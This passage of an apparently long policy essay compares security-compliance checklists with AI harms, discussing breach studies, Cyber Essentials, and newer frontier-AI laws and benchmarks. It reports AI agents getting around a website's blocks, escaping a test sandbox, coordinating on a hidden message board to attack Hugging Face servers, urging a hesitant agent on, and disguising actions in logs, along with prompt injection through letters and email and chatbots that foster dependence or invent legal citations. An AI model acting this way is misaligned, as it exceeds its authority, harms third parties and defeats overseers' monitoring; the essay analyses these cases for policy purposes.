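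Their method of counting may matter more. They counted a breach at a hospital group against every hospital in the group, which gave them 515 hospitals with a breach between 2005 and 2010. Kwon and Johnson had found 234 in the same databases. If large groups also own more security technology, this method could create part of the link by itself. Two careful teams using much of the same data disagreed about which hospitals had been breached, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on either study alone.

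Kwon and Johnson, in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, later used a design better suited to isolating the effect of compliance. They matched hospitals that had attested to meeting a federal standard for electronic health records, which included protecting patient data, with similar hospitals that hadn't. They then compared how breaches changed in each group. This removes the effect of any constant difference between the groups, such as one having always been more careful.

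The results were mixed. Hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but no further improvement the next year. Accidental breaches by staff rose in the short term and fell later, perhaps because people needed time to learn the new systems. Attestation had no detectable link with deliberate breaches by insiders. A hospital could still have hired a new head of security in the same year that it attested, and any resulting drop in breaches would be wrongly attributed to attestation. But this is probably the best evidence from hospitals that complying with a standard can reduce some kinds of breach.

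### Whether compliant companies get breached

The payment-card industry has a much stronger claim that compliance improves security. Verizon, which investigates breaches and also sells compliance assessments, wrote in its 2015 PCI Compliance Report that in ten years its investigators had not found a breached company that was fully compliant at the time of the breach. If compliance were useless, some of those companies should have been compliant.

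Low compliance alone is unlikely to explain this result, even though it means investigators would rarely meet a compliant company. Park and Hastings quote later Verizon figures, which put full compliance at 43.4% of organisations in 2020, 32.4% in 2022 and 14.3% in 2023, when companies were preparing for a new version of the standard. If 32.4% of companies were compliant and compliance offered no protection, the chance that ten breached companies would all be non-compliant would be 0.676¹⁰, or about 2%. Verizon investigated far more than ten, so the chance would be even smaller.

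A better explanation is that investigators and auditors apply different tests. An auditor checks samples, often on a date the company has prepared for. An investigator arrives after the breach, knows roughly where the attacker got in, and has every reason to keep looking until they find a control that failed. If a company kept each of the 851 controls in order 99.9% of the time, and the controls failed independently, all of them would be in order only 43% of the time, so on most days an investigator could truthfully report that the company wasn't fully compliant.

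The industry's defence that breached companies weren't truly compliant is circular. If a breach proves that a company had a weakness, and any weakness proves that it wasn't compliant, no breach can ever count against the standard. Target's auditors certified it as compliant in September. It may not have been compliant in November, but then the certificate didn't show what customers and banks took it to show.

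A fair test would judge breached and unbreached companies the same way, preferably before anyone knew which had been breached. A researcher could take every company certified in a given year, find a similar group without certificates and count the breaches in both. Companies whose security lapsed after the audit would stay in the certified group, because a buyer who relies on a certificate can't tell them apart.

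### Who chooses to comply

Insurance claims come closer to such a test. Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme built around five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, limits on user access, and protection against malware. Organisations can assess themselves and have their answers verified. DSIT, the UK's technology department, explains that they can also apply for a "Plus" certificate, which adds independent testing.

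In a 2024 speech for the tenth anniversary of the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme, published by the government as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim on their insurance. An earlier official figure was 80%. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) explains that the 80% figure compared organisations with the same insurance policy, which rules out differences in what the insurer covers. CyberSmart sells help with certification, but the figure came from the National Cyber Security Centre.

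The main difficulty in judging whether certification improves security is selection, because careful organisations are more likely to get certified and would have had fewer breaches anyway. The Record reports that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024. That is fewer than 1%, so the certified organisations are unlikely to be typical.

It is possible to work out how strong selection would have to be. Suppose that uncertified organisations make 100 claims per 10,000 policies. A 92% difference means that certified ones make 8. The effect of the scheme then depends on how many claims the certified organisations would have made without it:

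| Claims without the scheme | Claims with the scheme | Reduction due to the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (no more careful than others) | 8 | 92% |
| 50 | 8 | 84% |
| 20 | 8 | 60% |
| 8 (all of the difference is selection) | 8 | 0% |

For the scheme to have no effect, its members would have to be more than twelve times safer than everyone else to begin with. That seems unlikely for a certificate that many small firms get because a customer asks for it. The true reduction is probably below 92%, but still substantial. (Claims can also differ for reasons unrelated to security. Certification often comes with free insurance, for instance, and a small firm may forget that it has it.)

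Selection is less of a problem when firms are required to certify. St James's Place, a British wealth manager, requires the firms in its network to hold the Plus certificate. According to IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*, the company reports around 80% fewer security incidents as a result. IASME runs the scheme and has an interest in its success, and the summary gives no comparison with similar firms outside the network, so incidents might have fallen for other reasons. Still, the result points in the same direction as the insurance figures, and a company that imposes a requirement on thousands of advisers has some incentive to check whether it was worth the effort.

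### What carries over to AI

Cyber Essentials has the best results of any scheme here and is one of the simplest. It targets common attacks that defenders understand well. The security professionals surveyed by Stevens and colleagues complained most about new or sophisticated threats, for which a fixed list is least useful. The scheme's controls change little from year to year, so a firm that passed in March is probably still protected in June. Insurers count the claims, which lets the government find out whether the scheme works. Familiar attacks, stable controls and measured outcomes together account for much of the pattern in the results, though no study has tested these three conditions directly.

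Some of the risks of the hospital's AI assistant meet them and others don't:

| Risk | Is the problem well understood? | Does the safeguard stay effective? | Does anyone count the failures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider steals stored records | Yes | Mostly | Partly, through breach disclosure |
| Hidden instructions in a scanned letter | The method is known, but attackers can vary the wording | It may fail when the model or its tools change | Only if someone notices |
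| A summary gives a wrong dose | Yes, as a type of error | It needs retesting with each new model | Only if someone checks the record |
| A summary leaves out an allergy | Yes, as a type of error | It needs retesting with each new model | Rarely, because nothing looks wrong |

The hospital's six data-protection questions mostly concern the first row, and experience in security suggests they are worth asking. An AI system relies on ordinary servers and passwords, and attackers will use ordinary methods against it.

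For the other rows, the lack of stable safeguards is the most obvious obstacle. Target's certificate was about two months old when the breach happened. An AI vendor can replace the model behind its product the week after an audit. A checklist could deal with this by requiring new tests after every model change, provided it defined a change more clearly than the tax standard did.

Counting failures is harder and probably more important. Researchers can debate whether Cyber Essentials works because insurers have claims to compare, but patients may never learn that a faulty summary harmed them. If regulators want hospitals and vendors to report such errors, they should avoid the grid standard's mistake of fining organisations that report their own failures.

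A hospital can do some of the counting itself. It could pick 100 summaries at random each week and have a doctor compare them with the full records. If 4% of summaries left out something serious, the doctor would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one case in the first week. For an error that affects one summary in 1,000, the chance is about 10% a week. The doctor would take around ten weeks on average to find the first case, and by then a hospital that produces 5,000 summaries a week would have issued about 50 summaries with that error.

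## Harms that the data categories do not describe

By checking 100 summaries a week, the hospital would learn how often its assistant invents or omits facts. AI systems can also cause harm by breaking into another organisation's computers, obeying a stranger's instructions or becoming somebody's closest companion. Data-protection categories classify information, so they describe these harms poorly, although the most closely related data or security control sometimes helps.

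### Agents that break in

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's research team asked an internal AI agent to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The site blocked it repeatedly, but it found a way around the blocks. The agent read both public and non-public files and wrote files to the server, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026).

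The direct damage seems to have been small. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that nobody's personal information was believed to have been affected, though the investigation was continuing.

A personal-data filter could not have stopped this, because the files apparently contained no personal data. The agent needed no account or password because the site had a flaw, and repairing that flaw as part of ordinary security maintenance would have kept the agent out. However, an organisation that ranks its systems by the sensitivity of their data would probably put a public statistics site near the bottom of the repair list. The relevant safeguard for OpenAI would have been a limit on what the agent could do after a website refused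 its request. None of the hospital's six questions covers such a limit.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but didn't notify Services Australia until 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach. It emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. Data-breach laws often set notification deadlines only for breaches of personal data, so they may not set one for an intrusion like this.

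The July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, was much larger. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents stuck on these 198 tasks escaped their isolated test environment, exchanged messages and looked for help on other companies' systems. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset.

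Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, because they believed it checked how they had reached their answers. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. An analyst who began by asking what an attacker might want from Hugging Face would have had trouble predicting this motive.

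OpenAI reported that the incident didn't affect its customers' data. But Hugging Face said the agents accessed five datasets belonging to Hugging Face customers (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). If a hospital's questionnaire had asked only whether the incident exposed OpenAI customers' data, OpenAI could have truthfully answered no.

The fourth question on the hospital's checklist relies on logs, but the investigation also found that agents had successfully disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. A hospital that relies on logs should therefore make sure the assistant can't alter them.

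METR's evidence has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use for its experiments.

Both incidents show what a capable agent can do when its safeguards are weak. They involved internal models without the safeguards usual in public products, so they don't establish how often a commercial assistant would behave this way. A hospital assistant that couldn't get a patient's old scan from another clinic might look for another way into that clinic's system, and a vendor's security certificate may reveal little about whether the assistant would do this.

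### Instructions in a letter

An outsider can give the assistant hidden instructions without breaking into the hospital's systems, by putting text addressed to it in a letter, email or web page. The assistant reads the text as part of its normal work and may treat it as a command, because language models have no reliable way to separate material they should describe from instructions they should follow. It then acts with whatever permissions the hospital has given it, and might send a record to a stranger, cancel an appointment or leave a drug out of a summary.

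Access control is the closest match on a security checklist, but it would probably detect nothing, because the log would show an authorised assistant opening the correct record for an authorised doctor. A personal-data filter could stop some disclosures if it checks the tool that sends the message. It can't detect that the assistant left a drug out of a summary because it followed an instruction in a letter.

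Guardrails with filters for prompt attacks address the problem directly. Detecting these attacks is harder than detecting patients' names, because an attacker can keep rewording the instructions to avoid the filter. Suppose a filter catches 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent. An attacker who sends 20 differently worded letters then has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one through. Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent, but an attacker could also learn from the failures.

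In 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. A single email could have made Copilot leak internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had affected no customers.

The Hugging Face incident included a related failure without an outside attacker. One agent reasoned that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of how agents can be manipulated because they don't consistently distrust goals from other agents.

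Better filters would help, but limiting what the assistant can do would probably help more. The hospital could require a doctor's approval before the assistant sends anything based on an outside letter. It could also use one model to read letters and another to send messages, and allow only a few fixed fields to pass between them. An attacker could still corrupt a summary, but would find it much harder to get a record out of the hospital.

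### Harm through a relationship

A companion chatbot can hurt its user even when no outsider is involved and no information goes to the wrong person. A lonely person might start talking to it every evening. The chatbot agrees with most of what they say and presents itself as someone who cares about them. Over several months the person comes to trust its advice and may see less of their friends. If the chatbot then encourages them to skip meals or stay in an abusive relationship, they are more likely to do it.

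Stanford HAI describes a 2025 study in which Zhang and colleagues analyzed more than 35,000 conversation excerpts from an online community for users of Replika, a companion app. Of the six groups of harms in the study, only privacy violations are mainly a data-protection matter. The others were abusive or hateful language, harassment and violence, self-harm, false information, and breaches of the trust that people expect in a relationship.

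The researchers also distinguished four roles for the chatbot, which could commit, instigate, facilitate or enable a harm. They called it "algorithmic compliance" when users accepted harmful behaviour because they trusted the chatbot or depended on it.

The excerpts came from an online community, and people may be more likely to share unusually funny, touching or disturbing conversations. The study is therefore better evidence of what kinds of harm occur than of how often they occur.

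INTIMA, a benchmark by Kaffee and colleagues, tests the chatbots' side of these relationships more systematically. It has 368 prompts based on 31 behaviours and classifies each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or being neutral. A reply that flatters the user or discourages other relationships counts as reinforcing, and one that suggests talking to a friend counts as maintaining a boundary. Across the four models tested (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4), reinforcing replies were more common. The balance varied by developer, which suggests it is partly a design choice. But the benchmark scores replies rather than their effects on people, and some users may benefit from a warm answer.

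A data-protection checklist for a companion app would cover consent, encryption and deletion. These matter greatly when people confide in a chatbot, but an app could meet all three requirements and still isolate its users. The controls can also make dependence harder to detect, because a company has to compare a user's conversations over weeks to notice it, while data-protection law encourages the company to collect little data and delete it early. Chalkidis and Søgaard point out that detecting such effects may mean monitoring whole dialogues and comparing several of them, which most other threats don't require and a guardrail that screens each message separately can't do.

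The gap also has causes other than legal compliance. Stanford HAI says that most AI safety frameworks leave out relational harms too, since they focus on risks such as inaccurate and toxic output. Chalkidis and Søgaard note that an influential list of AI risks by Weidinger and colleagues already included harms from human-computer interaction. They recommend that chatbots encourage users to disengage, but see no apparent economic incentive for companies to do this. A company without a compliance checklist would still want people to use its app, although some legislatures have begun to regulate companion chatbots directly.

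### Confident errors

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over court filings that cited fake decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked the chatbot for precedents, and it produced plausible case names and quotations. When he asked whether a case was real, the chatbot's reply was yes. Protecting the client's data wouldn't have prevented the error.

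A lawyer or doctor can work safely with a source that indicates when it can't answer. Stanford HAI's 2026 report includes results from AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions in six domains, including law and health. The test rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, but does not penalise declining to answer. Across 26 models, hallucination rates ranged from 22% to 94%.

A 94% rate doesn't mean that 94% of a model's answers were false. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, leaves out the questions a model answers correctly and measures how often the model gave a wrong answer to the rest instead of declining or answering in part. The test's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Here are two hypothetical models, each answering 100 questions:

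| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 36 | 4 | 36 ÷ 40 = 90% | 24 |
| Model B | 40 | 15 | 45 | 15 ÷ 60 = 25% | 25 |

The two models score almost the same, but they would cause different problems in a hospital. Model A answers more questions correctly than Model B but also makes more than twice as many false statements. It might suit a pharmacist who checks every answer against a reference book, while Model B would be much safer for a patient at home. A buyer can't choose between them from the test alone, because the right choice depends on who relies on the answer and what happens next.

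These were also quiz questions, whereas a hospital's assistant can usually use the patient's record. Another test in the same report measures how often models add false information when they summarise news articles. The 15 lowest rates were between 1.8% and 5.4%. Medical records are longer and messier than news articles, so a hospital's own rate may be higher.

Stanford HAI describes KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions that tests whether models can tell knowledge from belief. GPT-4o scored 98.2% on questions about true beliefs but 64.4% when the user stated a false belief as their own. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Stanford HAI worries that such a model could reinforce a wrong diagnosis if a patient had a mistaken belief. However, many of the questions only ask the model to confirm what the user believes, and a model can fail them by correcting the user's facts instead. That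 would be a nuisance in a medical interview, where the doctor needs to know what the patient thinks, but it is different from agreeing with the patient's mistaken belief.

The closest data-protection rule is the GDPR's accuracy duty, which could cover a false diagnosis. It wouldn't apply to an invented court decision or a wrong maximum dose for a drug, since neither is about a particular person. The grounding check described earlier could catch some of these errors, but only if the system has a reliable document to compare the answer with.

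### Old failures under new names

A security professional could reasonably reply that much of this is familiar. The Medicare site had a flaw that let someone in without a password, and Hugging Face's attackers used stolen credentials, as human attackers often do. As remedies, OpenAI says it is creating more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and improving its monitoring. Security standards have included measures like these for years.

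Hidden instructions also have a long history. In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a program that was allowed to write to a protected folder. A user without that permission told the program to save its output as the company's billing file, and the program overwrote the billing records. Hardy called this a "confused deputy", because the program used its own authority on someone else's behalf. An assistant that obeys instructions hidden in a scanned letter makes much the same mistake.

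The comparison is useful, but the old remedies only partly apply to language models. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, the database attack that the website scanners missed, by sending commands and data separately. A language model receives both as one stream of text, and developers have no equally dependable way to separate them.

OpenAI's experience also shows how an ordinary security response can fall short. In early July, agents overloaded an internal system and caused an outage. The security team opened an incident, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the agents' message board. OpenAI then restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board. Another team had seen signs of it in late May, but the leaders of the July response didn't know about it. They had repaired the weaknesses without realising that the agents would look for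 new ones.

How a company classifies an event can also determine who hears about it. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI classified its agents' activity on a wiki as research, as it had most earlier cases of misaligned behaviour, which usually appeared in research publications. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face breach through the normal security process and disclosed it promptly. Classifying more of these events as security failures might therefore lead to faster warnings.

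The security argument covers most of what happened in the two break-ins and part of the problem with hidden instructions. It doesn't cover companion chatbots or confident errors like those in the New York lawyers' case. In these situations, nobody gains unauthorised access, and the software may be working as its developer intended.

### Duties that have no list

The best defence of the law is that it combines lists with duties that depend on the circumstances, because legislators and judges have long known that they can't name every danger in advance.

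HIPAA's Security Rule requires a hospital to accurately and thoroughly assess the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its electronic health records. Integrity means that nobody alters or destroys the records without authority. A hospital that takes this duty seriously should consider whether hidden instructions could make its AI assistant change a record, even though the rule doesn't mention AI.

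The GDPR requires security "appropriate to the risk", based on how likely and how severe the effects on people would be. An organisation must also assess the impact of processing in advance if it is likely to be high-risk. Both duties resemble a harm model, but they apply only to the processing of personal data, so they might not have covered the Medicare statistics.

Negligence has no such restriction. It asks whether someone who owed others a duty of care failed to take reasonable precautions and caused damage as a result. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. A party is careless if it skips a precaution when

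B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident and L the loss if it happens. Suppose it would cost the hospital $40,000 a year to have a pharmacist check the doses in its summaries. If the check would prevent a 10% yearly chance of an injury costing $1 million, the expected loss is $100,000, and skipping the check would be careless. If the chance were 2%, the expected loss would be $20,000 and the hospital could reasonably skip it. Courts rarely have numbers this neat, but the reasoning is the same as in the earlier table of harms, where likelihood times severity gave each harm its weight.

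US consumer law also bans unfair practices. Under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC can act before anyone is hurt.

The table gives a rough view of how far these duties reach. Courts could disagree with some of the entries.

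| Harm | HIPAA risk assessment | GDPR security duty | Negligence | Unfair practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into another organisation | Only if health records are at risk | Only if personal data is at risk | Yes, if the victim can prove damage | Possibly, if consumers suffer |
| Hidden instructions change a patient's summary | Probably | Yes | Yes, if the patient is injured | Possibly |
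| A companion chatbot isolates its user | Rarely, since HIPAA doesn't cover most such apps | Weakly | Possibly, but the cause is hard to prove | Yes, if the injury is substantial |
| A chatbot invents a court decision or a dose | Usually not | Usually not | Yes, often against the professional who relied on it | Possibly, especially if the seller exaggerated its accuracy |

At least one legal duty could apply in every row, so the law does not ignore these harms. In 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered the developer of the chatbot app Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. It later fined the company €5 million. But the violations it found concerned the legal basis for using the data, the privacy notice and the lack of age checks. The developer could correct all three without changing an adult's conversations with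 the chatbot.

An open-ended duty also helps only if someone does the work it requires. On a checklist, HIPAA's risk assessment can become the question "Has the hospital completed a risk assessment?", and the hospital could answer yes with a document copied from last year. Negligence is harder to reduce to a form, but a claim usually follows an injury, and the patient has to know that the software caused it.

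### California and the FTC

California is now testing how far such duties reach. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack. The suit relies on two laws that were not written for AI: the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares.

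OpenAI acknowledges in its own report that its models escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports Bonta's further allegations that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and made deceptive promises about safety. According to Xinhua, the complaint also says that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. The claims in the suit remain allegations until a court rules on them.

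OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It points to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. OpenAI's precautions could still have been unreasonable even if other labs face the same problem, although a court might compare them with what other labs were doing at the time.

California is seeking court orders that would change how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it treated 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, which is negligible for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted one violation for each of a million users who received a misleading promise, the total would be $5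 billion. The court orders might matter more than the penalties, since a judge could require specific safeguards.

The FTC's inquiries are at an earlier stage. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency was looking into possible violations of consumer-protection law and had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean that the agency has found a violation or will bring a case.

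The FTC asked about privacy policies and safety incidents in the same inquiry, which suggests that a broad duty can cover both data protection and other harms. But because part of the California complaint relies on what OpenAI told investigators and the public, enforcing such duties might lead other developers to write less down or keep outsiders away. METR says it considered this danger while drafting its report, because a critical investigation could discourage companies from inviting another. Courts and regulators could reduce the risk by penalizing companies less when they promptly report their own failures and more when they hide them.

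## Laws that name severe AI harms

Some newer laws name severe AI harms directly, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and the loss of human control over a model, unlike the general laws behind California's suit and the FTC's inquiries. AI developers wrote policies on these harms before legislators required such policies, whereas the laws came first for personal data.

### From company policy to law

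A *frontier safety framework* is a document in which a developer sets out the severe risks it tests its strongest models for and what it will do when a model reaches given thresholds. Most frameworks rely on if-then rules. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can give a beginner real help with making a biological weapon, the company will withhold the model until its safeguards can withstand a specified attack by experts. To apply the rule, the company has to test both the model and the safeguards, and it should pause if it can't get the safeguards to work.

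Such a rule is much closer to a harm model than a list of identifiers is, because it describes who might do harm and how. But it usually leaves out how likely that harm is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that none of twelve developers published probability or severity scores for the risks they had identified.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI released a first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. No law required either document. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, companies promised governments they would publish such frameworks. By late 2025 twelve had done so, and Stelling and colleagues list six that hadn't, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

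The EU gave its AI Act final approval in the same month as the Seoul summit, so companies that wrote frameworks later knew a law was coming. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced over half of the frameworks in 2025. The Seoul promise also had a deadline in February 2025, so it is hard to tell whether the promise or the law prompted those frameworks.

The EU's Code of Practice, which spells out what the Act requires of developers of the most capable general-purpose models, followed in July 2025. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, which critics called technically infeasible. Newsom asked for an approach based on evidence about how AI was developing, and a working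 group responded with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended the principle of "trust but verify". In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which was narrower and less strict than SB 1047. It took effect in January 2026.

### What each regime demands

The AI Act requires developers of models with *systemic risk*, meaning harm that could spread widely through society, to test them and to assess and reduce the risks. Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that regulators presume a company that follows the Code is meeting the matching duties in the Act, though a company can comply in another way. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), the office has been able to demand documents, run its own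 evaluations and request corrective measures since 2 August 2026.

SB 53 applies in full to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework, follow it, and not mislead anyone about whether they do. They must also generally report harmful incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are at imminent risk of death or serious injury (Fortune, 2026). The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of these companies.

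New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires a published framework and sets a 72-hour limit for reporting critical safety incidents (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois has gone further on verification. Its SB 315 requires developers to update their framework every year, publish a report before releasing a new or modified frontier model, and undergo an annual independent audit (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). The audits start in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

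The federal government has no comparable law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary commitment instead. The companies promised robust internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball).

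The commitment had no dates until December, when the companies accepted the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company must form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors could therefore start work a month before the companies have set the standards to audit against, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits.

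The regimes divide the work as follows:

| | Who lists the harms | Who sets the thresholds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The Code, though developers must look for others | The developer, with reasons | The AI Office |
| California SB 53 | The statute | The developer | The attorney general, usually after something goes wrong |
| New York RAISE Act | The statute | The developer | State authorities, usually after something goes wrong |
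| Illinois SB 315 | The statute | The developer | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 |
| White House commitment | Mostly the developer | The developer | An auditor whom the developer hires |

Under all five, the developer decides how dangerous a model has to be before a safeguard becomes necessary.

### The harms on the list

The EU Code specifies four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The list was a compromise. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes how negotiators disputed whether the Code should concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to others, such as violations of fundamental rights. The Code includes fundamental rights among five broad areas of concern, but the four specified risks barely cover them.

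These laws start from a harm model, but it covers only the largest harms. The Code's definition of manipulation concerns large populations and people who make high-stakes decisions, which hardly fits a companion chatbot that isolates one lonely user. In California, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while a hospital assistant that gets doses wrong would usually injure one patient at a time. Adding a vendor's frontier framework to the hospital's six questions would add little or no coverage of the eight harms in the earlier table. The laws fit the Hugging Face incident much better, and a class action over it cites SB 53.

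A list based on a harm model can also go out of date. Stelling and colleagues found that no developer committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk during testing, although Meta and Cohere described some monitoring for such risks after release.

### Whether public tests cover those harms

Legislators can name a harm before anyone has a good test for it. *Bench-2-CoP* measured how far popular public benchmarks covered the 13 model capabilities and nine *propensities*, or behavioural tendencies, on the Code's list. The researchers reviewed public documents from five leading developers to see which benchmarks they used. They excluded coding and mathematics tests, chose five of the rest and added a newer exam that none of the developers had reported. Of the 194,955 questions in these six benchmarks, 59% come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects.

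Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, labelled each question with every capability or tendency the question tested. To check these labels, the researchers compared them with experts' labels for 597 questions. Agreement was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers then averaged the results across benchmarks so that MMLU wouldn't dominate them. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions tested the tendency to hallucinate, 31.2% tested reliability and 17.2% tested bias. The total exceeds 100% because a question could have several labels. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research. None tested whether models would collude or conflict with one another. Only five questions concerned autonomy.

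The researchers also added up the questions relevant to each of the Code's four risks:

| Risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions directly on the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on weapons capabilities |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive hacking |
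| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 on evading oversight or self-replication |

The 88.2% for manipulation is misleading because it consists almost entirely of questions on hallucination and bias, and counts some of them twice. Many of the hallucination questions are ordinary MMLU exam questions, which were included because a wrong answer to a factual question counted as a hallucination. Nearly all of the loss-of-control total comes from 813 questions on misalignment, but most of these test knowledge of ethical theories, so a model could answer them correctly and still resist being shut down.

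The study left out developers' dedicated risk tests, including confidential ones with outside evaluators such as METR. It also left out SecureBio, even though the researchers list it as a biological-risk test that both OpenAI and Anthropic used, so the 17 weapons questions understate what developers had publicly reported. The researchers reply, fairly, that confidential tests aren't part of any standard public system of accountability. The study is good evidence that a company can't demonstrate compliance with the Code by citing popular benchmarks, but weak evidence about how much risk testing the company does.

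Public tests now exist for all four risks. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four risks and tests 18 models on them. The final scores exclude answers to the original questions, because models might have seen those questions in training. Instead, the scores use versions of each question changed in four ways, for example by rewording, and versions placed in a simulated workplace with documents, earlier messages and pressure to complete a task.

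The safety scores run from 0 to 100. When the researchers counted only a model's worst response to each question, scores fell by 14 to 37 points compared with the average. Part of that fall would occur even if every version of a question were equally hard. If a model responds safely 90% of the time and its results are independent, its average score is 90, but it responds safely to all five versions of a question only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so its score falls by 31 points. The worst-case score is still the relevant one when an attacker can keep rephrasing a request.

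The altered questions aren't perfect substitutes for the originals. A human rater judged that 83% of a sample still tested the same harm, and questions on manipulation changed the most. Emmerson and colleagues also warn that their public results dashboard doesn't fully measure systemic risk or legal compliance. Users may not notice the warning. Of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it didn't represent.

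### How firm the promises are

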